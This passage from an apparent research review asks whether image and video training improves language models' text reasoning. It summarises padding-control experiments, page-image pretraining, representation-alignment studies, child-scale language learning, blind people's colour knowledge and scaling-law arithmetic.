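| Outcome at 3 billion active parameters | Images | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Legal actions, wrong or incomplete tower | 523 | 1,121 |
| An action that broke the rules | 882 | 427 |
| Answer cut off at the length limit | 14 | 0 |

Among legal plans that failed, 73% of the padding model's had too few actions to reach the goal, compared with 44% of the image-trained model's. Wu and colleagues think image training may have helped the model represent the goal arrangement without teaching it to follow the rules. Many of the image-trained model's illegal actions were attempts to pick up a covered block. Another possible explanation is that this model simply writes longer plans, which are more likely to finish the tower but also give it more chances to break a rule. Researchers could test these explanations by requiring both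 models to continue until they had used the minimum number of actions needed, then comparing where each block ended up.

Models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one navigation problem, the model trained on images replaced a move down with a move to the right, lost track of several objects, and still named the correct destination. Wu and colleagues checked the written reasoning of all 12 models on eight problems and found that only 13 of the 27 correct answers followed from consistent reasoning. At the largest size, the model trained on images gave four correct answers and the padding model gave two, but each had only two with consistent reasoning. Eight problems are far too few to rule out real spatial gains, but they do suggest that complete plans, as in Blocksworld, are a better test than single answers, which a model can get right by luck.

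### What a test on a leading model would need

This evidence comes from small models. The largest model in *More Than Seeing* had 3 billion active parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, whereas Kimi K2.5 trained on about 15 trillion. Wu and colleagues trained each model once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. They computed the loss on text alone and used no video, so their models never had to predict what a scene would look like or what would happen next. People who expect transfer from video care most about those skills.

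The padding test compares images with blanks, so it shows whether images contain something a model can use in text. But a developer would be choosing between images and more text, perhaps including text chosen to teach spatial reasoning, and the test doesn't show that images would help more than that text.

A convincing experiment on a leading model would need at least three training runs with equal total compute: one with real images, one with padding in place of the images, and one with more text instead. The first two would use the same text, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the images. The third would show whether images help more than extra text does. A fourth run that also learned to predict video would test the stronger form of the transfer claim. All the models would then need the same post-training, because much of a modern model's reasoning skill comes from that stage.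 The tests would have to be new and free of images, with enough non-spatial problems to show whether any benefit extends beyond spatial reasoning.

The main obstacle is the compute required. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1,500 times as many as the largest run in *More Than Seeing*. Nobody is likely to repeat a run that size several times with different random seeds. But repeating the small runs would be feasible, and would at least show whether the spatial gains exceed the usual variation between runs.

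The results so far don't settle what such a test would find. The spatial gap was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters, zero at 340 million, 1.2 at 874 million and 4.4 at 3 billion. The last increase might mean that larger models get more from images, but there is no smooth trend to extrapolate. A model trained on trillions of words may already have learned from written descriptions what these small models learned from pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* raises the opposite possibility, that a model with more than a trillion parameters could have enough capacity to use image generation as an internal simulator, which might help it reason about physical problems in text.

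## Can images improve the reasoning of a model already trained on text?

Training from scratch gives the cleanest comparison, but many developers start with a finished language model and add images later. In several 2026 studies, this training raised scores on text-only questions, usually by a few points. The images seem to have helped mainly by preserving knowledge that is lost when documents are converted to text, or by giving the model practice at finding things in long inputs. None of these studies tests the stronger claim that learning from pictures how the physical world works improves a model's reasoning in text.

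### Early models often got worse at text

When developers train a language model on images, they usually change the same parameters that hold what it learned from text. Abilities that the new data rarely exercises can then fade, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (2026) compares InternVL2-2B, a vision-language model from 2024, with the corresponding language model, InternLM2-1.8B. The vision-language model scored lower on a set of maths problems (10.2% against 15.6%) but higher on a test of general knowledge (38.8% against 31.2%). InternVL2-2B had also learned to follow instructions, so images aren't the only difference between the two models.

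The usual remedy is to keep some text in the training data. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested how much text is best. They connected an image encoder to two of Meta's Llama language models without changing the language models. They then fine-tuned each on 186,000 instructions paired with good answers, varying only the share of examples without an image. Two of the mixtures copied the proportions used in earlier systems, LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1.

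| Model | Share of text-only examples | Average on image tests (%) | Average on text tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 58.8 |
| | 6% (as in LLaVA-1.5) | 57.5 | 58.7 |
| | 25% (as in Cambrian-1) | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| | 75% | 59.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Before fine-tuning | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| | 6% (as in LLaVA-1.5) | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| | 25% (as in Cambrian-1) | 62.6 | 67.8 |
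| | 75% | 62.3 | 71.6 |

With 75% text, the models did about as well on image tasks as with either of the other mixtures, and better on text tasks. They also needed only about half as many training tokens as with the LLaVA proportions, because each image takes up hundreds of tokens. Some scores fell much further than the averages. On CosmosQA, a reading test about everyday situations, the smaller model fell from 67.8% to 47.6% with the LLaVA proportions, but only to 64.8% with 75% text.

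When Tu and colleagues raised the share of text in steps of 12.5 percentage points, scores on text kept improving. If the image examples had taught the models something useful for text, replacing them should have hurt those scores somewhat. This is evidence against transfer from images to text, though only for a short stage of training on fairly simple visual tasks. A text control matters here because most of these mixtures raised text scores above their starting point, and without the text-heavy version it would be easy to credit the images.

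### Scientific papers as text and as pictures

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, compared training on images with training on text from the same documents. They continued the pretraining of four models on a collection of scientific PDFs. One copy of each model received plain text extracted by a program called MinerU2.5, while the other received pictures of the pages. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the text came to about 80 billion tokens and the pictures to about 20 billion. Both copies also trained on the same 100 billion or so tokens of ordinary text and then went through the same fine-tuning.

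The training on pictures worked as follows:

1. Run a frozen image encoder on the page to get one vector for each area of 32 × 32 pixels, which can hold several characters of small print.
2. Discard the blank areas, such as margins, and put the remaining vectors in order from left to right and top to bottom.
3. Give the vectors to the language model, which predicts the next one at each position.
4. Check whether the prediction is closer to the correct vector than to other vectors in the same batch.

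The loss for one prediction is

image loss = −log [exp(s₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the correct vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The sum runs over the prediction's similarities sⱼ to all the vectors in the batch, including the correct one. The constant τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences between similarities. If the prediction has a similarity of 0.7 to the correct vector and 0.6 and 0.5 to the two others in the batch, the fraction is about 0.77 and the loss about 0.26.

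Like LeCun's JEPA, the model predicts representations rather than the page's pixels. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that had to reproduce the pixels. Training took about 1.4 times as long, and scores on text reasoning hardly changed. This fits LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is wasteful, at least for printed pages.

Much of this training is reading. A page of physics is mostly words and symbols, so to predict what comes after "E = m", the model has to predict what "c²" looks like. It can therefore learn much of written science from the pictures.

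The table shows results on four text-only tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and AIME is a mathematics contest for American school students. Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision could already take in images, while Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 are language models.

| Model | Further training | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Humanity's Last Exam (%) |
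|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | None | 77.84 | 82.31 | 81.56 | 14.39 |
| | Parsed text | 76.24 | 83.91 | 89.58 | 15.70 |
| | Page images | 79.29 | 85.09 | 90.21 | 16.67 |
| Qwen 3 | None | 75.06 | 81.21 | 75.44 | 10.59 |
| | Parsed text | 74.94 | 81.52 | 74.99 | 11.39 |
| | Page images | 77.08 | 81.94 | 76.98 | 11.77 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | None | 27.46 | 47.24 | 8.02 | 6.41 |
| | Parsed text | 30.24 | 50.60 | 13.75 | 6.08 |
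| | Page images | 33.08 | 51.52 | 18.54 | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 39.71 | 59.48 | 24.17 | 6.75 |
| | Parsed text | 43.88 | 60.64 | 23.65 | 6.79 |
| | Page images | 47.10 | 62.77 | 24.27 | 7.17 |

Page images beat parsed text in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points, while using a quarter as many tokens. The four tests of each model share the same pair of training runs, so the 16 results aren't independent, but the same outcome in four different models is unlikely to be chance.

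The size of the advantage is less certain. For Qwen 3.5 on GPQA Diamond, the difference of 3.05 points is about six questions. Page images raised the model's score by only 1.45 points, and the rest of the difference arose because parsed text lowered it. In a separate comparison, on an unnamed model whose scores closely resemble Qwen 3's, the lead on GPQA Diamond was 1.0 points instead of 2.1.

The experiment also did not include a model trained only on the ordinary text, without the PDFs as either page images or parsed text. If such a model had done as well as the one trained on page images, the images would have added nothing and the parsed text would have done harm.

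### How much is due to poor text extraction?

A program that extracts text from a document can misread an equation, scramble a table or leave out a diagram. If a paper explains a circuit by referring to a figure, the explanation may make little sense in training text that lacks the figure. Page images keep the figure next to the words that describe it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore expected page images to help most where figures, equations and tables carry much of the information. When they sorted test examples by how much of this material each contained, the two kinds of training gave similar results on examples that were mostly text, and the lead of page images grew with the amount of such material. But the tests in this analysis included images, so the results don't establish that figures caused the gains on text-only questions. They show that the models got better at interpreting dense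 pages, as one would expect after training on 20 billion tokens of them.

Another experiment comes closer to answering this. In *Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence*, many of the same researchers trained language models on mathematical documents and reported average maths scores up to 40.2% higher than with text-only training. This gain is relative, like a rise from 10% to 14%. In control runs described in the supplement, where the images and text contained matching information, training on either gave similar results on two hard maths tests. Real pages, with their figures and formulas, gave the highest scores.

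So a picture of a sentence seems about as useful as the sentence, and the advantage probably comes from content that the extracted text lacks or distorts. Some of that content may be hard to express in words. A better extraction program might recover the rest more efficiently. Researchers could test this by training a third model on the papers' original source files, which contain the exact equations, together with written descriptions of the figures. If the model trained on page images still did better, the visual form itself would matter.

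The result is useful either way to developers who are running short of text, because their models can learn more from PDFs the developers already have. It provides little evidence about photographs or video, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with them. They also note that the method builds on earlier text training and doesn't replace it.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter model, also from Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose developers used page images in the same way. It scored 89.75% on MMLU-Pro, about two points more than Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model of the same size. But the developers also trained it on illustrated documents and specially selected images, then applied several kinds of post-training, and they report no version without the page images. Their use of page images suggests that the laboratory trusts the method at a larger scale,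 but it isn't separate evidence that the method improves reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning on visual tasks

Kimi K2.5 is also built on a finished language model, Kimi K2, which had trained on 15 trillion text tokens. After joint training on text and images, Kimi fine-tuned the new model on text examples alone, in which the model worked on images by writing Python code. For instance, it could estimate an object's size by turning a picture into black and white and counting pixels.

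After fine-tuning on the text examples alone, the model could locate objects, count them and read text in pictures. In preliminary experiments, adding examples with images to the fine-tuning gave much worse results on visual tasks that require tools, perhaps because good examples were scarce. The model had presumably already learned to connect pictures with words during the joint training, so it only had to learn from the text examples how to use that ability. As in Tu and colleagues' experiment, training on text improved the model's work with images.

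The fine-tuned model still ignored some images. Kimi then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by grading many of its attempts. DeepSeek used the same method for R1-Zero. Kimi's model had to locate and count objects, interpret charts and documents, and solve maths and science problems that require the picture. Its scores on three text-only tests also rose.

| Test | Before visual reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) | Gain |
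|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (long texts) | 56.7 | 58.9 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 | 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |

These results show that a model can go through a long stage of visual training without losing ability in text, unlike some early vision-language models. They don't show that the images caused the gains, because Kimi reports no comparison model trained on text problems with the same compute. A geometry problem with a diagram also requires algebra and several steps of reasoning, and a written problem could train these skills just as well. R1-Zero made very large gains with text problems alone. The gain on GPQA Diamond is also small, at about four more questions answered correctly.

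Kimi suggests that the visual tasks made the model less uncertain on written questions that involve something like counting or pulling facts out of a structured document. If so, the gains should be concentrated in those questions, but the overall scores can't show whether they are. A fair test would run equal amounts of reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, one with the original visual problems and the other with the same problems but full written descriptions in place of the pictures.

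### Tracking items by content instead of position

*Seeing to Generalize* traces an improvement on text tasks to a change inside the model. The researchers trained a small transformer on text-only puzzles. In each puzzle, one list names coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and a second list labels each shape, such as item a for the circle and item b for the triangle. The model must identify which item is red. It solved every puzzle with up to eight shapes, the most it had seen in training, but averaged only 37.2% accuracy on longer lists.

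The researchers then continued training the same model with pictures of the shapes in place of the first list, and finally with a mixture of 80% text puzzles and 20% picture puzzles. They never used more than eight shapes in training, but the model's average on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

To find out why, they ran the model on pairs of puzzles designed so that different strategies would give different answers, and copied internal activity from one run into the other. The text-only model had been tracking items by position, roughly as "the third shape on the list". This works on short lists but breaks down on lists longer than those in training. In a picture, a red circle can appear anywhere, so a model trained on pictures could not infer the circle's label from its location. It had to link the colour to the shape itself, and it continued to do so when it returned to text.

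Adding noise to text can also discourage the shortcut. Lengthening the text puzzles with noise, the control mentioned earlier, raised the score to 57.5%, nearly two-thirds of the gain from images. Adding noise to the image-trained model's puzzles raised its score to 83.6%. The researchers ask whether text with suitably varied positions could produce the whole effect without images.

They found a similar pattern in Alibaba's released models. The model reads a long text listing which foods people like and where they live, then has to name, for example, the city of the person who likes oranges. The vision-language version of Qwen 3 averaged 63.5%, compared with 48.2% for the language model. The gap was 5.4 points for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.2 for Qwen 2. In all three generations, the vision-language version relied more on what the text said, relative to where it appeared. But the released versions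 may also differ in other parts of their training, so images may not be the cause.

Better tracking of items might also help explain why models trained on real images do better at planning and navigation than models trained on blank padding, though nobody has tested this.

Other researchers have also found transfer on long inputs. In *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026), Veselka trained models with 24 and 32 billion parameters on long visual documents, with inputs of up to 344,000 tokens, and found that they also improved on long texts. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (2024) had found transfer in the other direction, from text to vision. The researchers trained a language model on long texts, then taught it to interpret images using only short examples. The model could then process extremely long videos without having trained on any.

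The transfer works in both directions, so the shared skill is probably finding and linking items in a long input, which doesn't depend on sight. Extra training on long texts is therefore the obvious alternative to training on images. Researchers could compare the two by training one copy of a model on long documents as page images and another on the same documents as accurate text, then testing both on long texts that neither has seen.

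## How much of the visual world can be learned from text?

The more a model can learn about the visual world from text, the less images can add to its reasoning. Researchers have studied this by comparing the internal representations of text and image models, testing what language models have learned about vision before they are given any images, and training models on about as many words as a child hears. People born blind offer a human comparison.

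### Do text and image models organise the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, including different modalities, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave. Tong and colleagues use the same allegory to stress what text leaves out, but Huh and colleagues think a good enough model can infer the underlying reality from its data.

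Their mathematical argument starts from the fact that some models learn to treat things as similar if they tend to appear together. In an idealised case, the similarity of a and b becomes, up to a constant,

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a) is how often a appears overall and P(a | b) is how often it appears close to b. If surfboards appear in 1% of all scenes but 20% of scenes with breaking waves, the ratio is 20 and the similarity is about 3.0. If every scene had exactly one description and every description fitted exactly one scene, these frequencies would be the same in photographs and in text, so both kinds of model would learn the same similarities.

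Real captions don't match images so exactly. No photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues therefore expect models of two modalities to agree only as far as the modalities share information. The argument works well for colour. When the researchers calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together, images and text both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

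To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues take a collection of images with captions. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each pair i, let A(i) be the k images most similar to its image and B(i) the k captions most similar to its caption. Then

score(i) = (number of pairs that appear in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if none of the neighbours match. Here is an invented example with five pairs and k = 2.

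| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | Wolf, mountain | Wolf, poodle | 0.5 |
| Wolf in snow | Husky, mountain | Husky, mountain | 1 |
| Poodle on a sofa | Cat, husky | Husky, cat | 1 |
| Cat on a sofa | Poodle, husky | Poodle, wolf | 0.5 |
| Snowy mountain | Wolf, husky | Husky, wolf | 1 |

The average is 0.8, but two models that picked neighbours at random would average 0.5 with so few items to choose from. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, they would average only about 0.01.

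Huh and colleagues found that better language models had internal representations more similar to those of vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the hypothesis. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report that supporters of language-only training think it vindicates them, because if every modality leads to the same representation, developers may as well use the most convenient one. Huh and colleagues infer that developers who want the best language model should also train it on images. But they add that the main advantage of paired images and text could be that a model needs less data. So even if the hypothesis is true, the value of images depends on how much text is available.

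### Broad categories agree, fine details don't

A small collection makes agreement easy. If it contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model may be another car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make.

Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbors (k = 10), agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but models of the same modality kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other. When the researchers instead set k to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of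 model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Longer captions closed only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Agreement between language and vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, it reached 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The language models agreed closely with one another about how photographs in the same category compare, so they were using at least some of the detail in the captions. This is evidence against the idea that text and images match poorly mainly because captions are too short.

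Researchers still disagree about whether stronger language models match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend towards closer agreement levelled off for recent models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) suggests that noisy captions hid the trend. With careful captions written by people, agreement with a vision model rose with scores on general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 language models) and science questions (0.73), but did not correlate significantly with scores on maths problems. Some pairs of separately trained vision and language models had agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pairs from the same modality. But these scores again compare each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they measure broad agreement.

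The evidence for convergence also depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for the values that unrelated networks would produce. According to Koepke and colleagues, this correction removed most of the evidence for overall convergence but left agreement about near neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found more shared structure beyond the nearest neighbours than chance would produce, but did not establish that it tends to grow with model size.

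There is therefore little evidence that larger language models are learning the fine detail of the visual world. But two models can know the same facts and organise them differently. A language model that groups cars by make might still correctly answer a question about how a parked car looks from behind, so researchers also need to test what the models can do.

### What language models learn before they see an image

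Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tested how different kinds of text prepare a model for images. They ran more than 100 experiments, most of them with models of 3 billion parameters, as follows:

1. Train a language model on text alone, usually 30 billion tokens.
2. Connect it to a finished image encoder, using a million captioned images to train only the connection.
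3. Fine-tune it on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which include images.
4. Test it on 16 benchmarks with images.

When only the text in the first step changes, differences in the final scores come from what the model learned by reading.

The researchers first trained 16 models, each on a single source of text. The models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, art or food did best on a group of tests that includes counting objects and judging spatial layout. The researchers then varied the mixture of text. Scores on image tests kept improving until about 75% of the text involved reasoning, whereas a small amount of text describing how things look gave most of the benefit available from that kind of text. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

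Surprisingly, code and proofs prepare a model for pictures better than further descriptions of what things look like. Han and colleagues think the model learns a general skill of reasoning from text and applies it to whatever the encoder supplies. The effects are modest, though. Average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures in their main search, and they used one random seed throughout. They also asked models to explain their answers about images and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code-related reasoning in the training text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%.

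Perception depended more on images. Scores for recognising objects and reading text in pictures varied with the choice of encoder, and they fell most when the researchers removed perception exercises from the fine-tuning data. Removing reasoning exercises lowered them much less. Text also helped perception somewhat, but no specialised source stood out. A broad collection of web pages worked best, especially for small objects, perhaps because it mentions so many different things.

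Models can learn some visual knowledge without images. Han and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models wrote programs that drew scenes. The drawings were good enough to train vision models that could handle real photographs.

These results support the view that a vision-language model gets much of its reasoning from language and learns from images how to connect that reasoning to what a camera records. They don't measure what images could add to reasoning, because every model in the main comparisons received the same image training. The blank-padding experiment in *More Than Seeing* did measure this, and the gains were mainly in spatial problems.

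### When text is scarce

Children hear at most about 100 million words while learning a language, far fewer than a language model needs. They may need fewer partly because they can see what people are talking about. If so, images should help most when a model has little text to learn from.

In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) tested this for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more words than a child might hear. They trained models from scratch on 10 million or 100 million words from Wikipedia, with up to 4 million images. The table gives scores on a test of grammar and a test of language understanding, neither of which used images.

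| Images | Grammar, 10M words | Grammar, 100M words | Understanding, 10M words | Understanding, 100M words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 71.3 | 65.5 | 70.4 |
| 40,000 | 64.0 | 70.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| 400,000 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| 4 million | 64.5 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 69.1 |

In Amariucai and Warstadt's experiments, ten times as much text raised the grammar score by more than 7 points, while adding images always changed it by less than 1 point. But this is a weak test of whether seeing helps, because the models had apparently not learned to connect words with pictures and so could hardly use the pictures to learn words. When asked to choose the right caption for an image from 1,000 options, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, which is chance. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

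Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, found a clearer but narrow benefit from images. They trained some models on captions alone and others on images paired with individual words from the captions. With little data, the models trained with images learned more efficiently which words are related and what features things have, such as that apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models had caught up or moved ahead. Images helped mainly with words for concrete things. The models trained with images did worse on verbs, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action.

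Combining images with whole captions brought little improvement over captions alone. Zhuang and colleagues found that one such model produced almost the same word judgments as the caption-only model. It seems to have learned from the surrounding words and made little use of the picture, so a better training method might get more out of images.

Later work has not found a multimodal training method that clearly improves language learning. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that most entries in BabyLM's multimodal track failed to beat the baselines, and that the organisers have since dropped the track. However, small amounts of video can teach a model which words go with which objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes separate models trained on head-camera recordings from three children, and all three learned these pairings. A model can't learn to pick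 out a ball in a picture from text alone, but learning to do so doesn't necessarily improve its grammar.

### Sensory knowledge and reading in larger models

Language models trained on far more text still have gaps in their sensory knowledge. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a study in which models rated words, for instance on how strongly people experience what the word names by sight or touch. Their ratings matched people's best on qualities that don't involve the senses or movement. These gaps may come partly from how researchers ask for the knowledge. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, fine-tuning a model on some human ratings substantially improved its ratings of other words.

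Image training doesn't reliably fill the gaps either. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that vision-language models did no better than their text-only counterparts at distinguishing sensory qualities. The best score, 72%, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018.

Any benefit may appear only for certain sentences. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, looked for one in brain scans and eye-tracking recordings of 52 adults reading 148 sentences about science. They gave the same sentences, without images, to three language models and to the vision-language models built from them. They then used each model's attention, which measures how strongly it links one word to another, to predict the readers' brain activity and how often their eyes jumped back to earlier words.

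Across the whole cortex, the two kinds of model predicted brain activity equally well. In two of the three pairs, the vision-language model was slightly better at predicting the backward jumps. It also predicted brain activity better, relative to the language model, for sentences with more words that people associate with sight. This explained 2.0% of the variation between sentences in one pair and 2.8% in the other. The third pair, whose developers had changed the language model much less when adding vision, showed neither effect.

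But the vision-language models had also trained on hundreds of billions of extra tokens, including text, so Wu, Ma and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the images from that of the extra training. Getting better at predicting a reader's eye movements also doesn't make a model better at reasoning.

### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a useful test of what language can teach because blind people can learn a banana's shape by touch, but not that it is yellow. According to *Consensus Paper*, many people blind from birth still know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about what causes an object's colour. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

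Blind people's knowledge of colour is less complete for particular objects. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. In an experiment described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Colour therefore did not organise their idea of fruit as it does for sighted people.

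People's knowledge of animals shows a similar division between broad and fine. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared how blind and sighted people judged the similarity of words. The squared correlation between their judgements was 0.87 for verbs involving the mouth, but only 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Koepke and colleagues found much the same in machines, where text was enough for the main categories but not for how items are arranged within them.

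The missing details don't seem to impair reasoning in general. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that people born blind may understand complicated sentences better than sighted people. That doesn't show that text is enough, because blind people also learn by touching, moving around and asking about what they don't understand.

The comparison can also underestimate how much can be learned from text. A leading language model is trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime, so its training data may well include the fact that bears are larger than cows, even if a blind adult has never heard anyone mention it.

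## Do the gains from scaling language models diminish?

People who want AI models to learn from images and video often argue that language models have reached a limit, so training larger ones on more text is no longer worthwhile. They may mean any of three things. The first is that each increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, which is true and follows from the formula that researchers fit to their results. The second is that each increase adds less to what a model can do. This fits poorly with the record since 2024, although the gains have required rapidly growing resources. The third is that developers are running out of good text. The supply is finite, but estimates of when it will run out span several years.

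### Each drop in loss is smaller than the last

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or compute grows. Wu and colleagues used this one in their experiment with blank padding:

L(C) = E + (C_c / C)^β

E is the level the curve approaches, C_c sets the scale, and β determines how quickly the loss falls. The second term, (C_c / C)^β, is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

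For ordinary text, β was 0.198 and E was about 1.83. Ten times the compute leaves about 63% of the reducible loss (10^−0.198 ≈ 0.63), and a hundred times the compute leaves about 40%. The table applies these values to a hypothetical model that starts with a reducible loss of 0.50.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Drop from the row above | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.500 | 2.330 | – | 10.3 |
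| 10× | 0.317 | 2.147 | 0.183 | 8.6 |
| 100× | 0.201 | 2.031 | 0.116 | 7.6 |
| 1,000× | 0.127 | 1.957 | 0.074 | 7.1 |
| 10,000× | 0.081 | 1.911 | 0.047 | 6.8 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 33 times the compute, and halving it again takes about 1,100 times the original amount. The scaling law therefore implies diminishing returns in loss. If a new model improves on its predecessor by less than the previous model did, that alone doesn't show that scaling has stopped working. To show that, researchers would have to find that large models have a higher loss than the law predicts.

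The values come from small models, and the curve describes only the range of compute that Wu and colleagues tested. The loss of 1.83 is a fitted estimate, not a known minimum for language.

Developers have responded to shrinking returns by using far more compute. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grew at the same rate and the fitted curve held, the reducible loss would fall by about 13% every seven months and halve in about three years.

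### Why ability can grow faster than loss falls

Users care about what a model can do, and loss measures that imperfectly. Because loss is an average over all tokens, it can barely change even when the model gets much better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether it solves a hard problem.

Tasks with many steps make the difference larger. Suppose a task has 18 steps that must all be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 15% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 40%, and at 99% in 83%. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% adds 25 percentage points, but halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds only 8. The same steady improvement can therefore look like a breakthrough on a long task and like little progress on a test the model has nearly mastered.

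Wu and colleagues' block-stacking test shows something similar. These are the scores of the models trained with images:

| Active parameters | Towers of 3–4 blocks (%) | Towers of 5–12 blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 590 million | 46.7 | 0 |
| 874 million | – | 0.8 |
| 3 billion | 67.5 | 16.6 |

The 590-million-parameter model could already build almost half of the short towers but none of the tall ones. Someone who tested only tall towers would have concluded that scaling didn't improve planning until the largest model. Compounding mistakes could plausibly explain the difference, but Wu and colleagues don't establish a cause or claim that the ability appears at a sharp threshold.

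Gains in ability can also slow down. The largest model's average score in general language rose quickly early in training and more gradually later. Some other gains come after pretraining, and scaling laws for pretraining loss would not have predicted them. For example, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics contest by 55 points.

### The claim that pretraining was ending

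In late 2024, many people in AI came to believe that scaling had stalled. The most prominent was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling. In November he told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at NeurIPS in Vancouver, he said that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024).

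His reason was that the supply of data is limited. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, he said that better hardware, better algorithms and larger data centres keep increasing computing power, while "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuels, as Liu Ziwei later did in Shanghai. The comparison holds even though data, unlike oil, can be copied, as The Decoder points out, because a second copy of a web page contains nothing new.

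Sutskever predicted the end of one method, but in the same talk he said that AI systems would learn to reason and would become less predictable as a result. People who quote him as evidence that language models have stopped improving usually leave out this prediction of further progress.

### Reasoning models and the scores of 2025 and 2026

Progress in 2025 came largely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes reasoning models as a major advance since January 2025, especially on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model.

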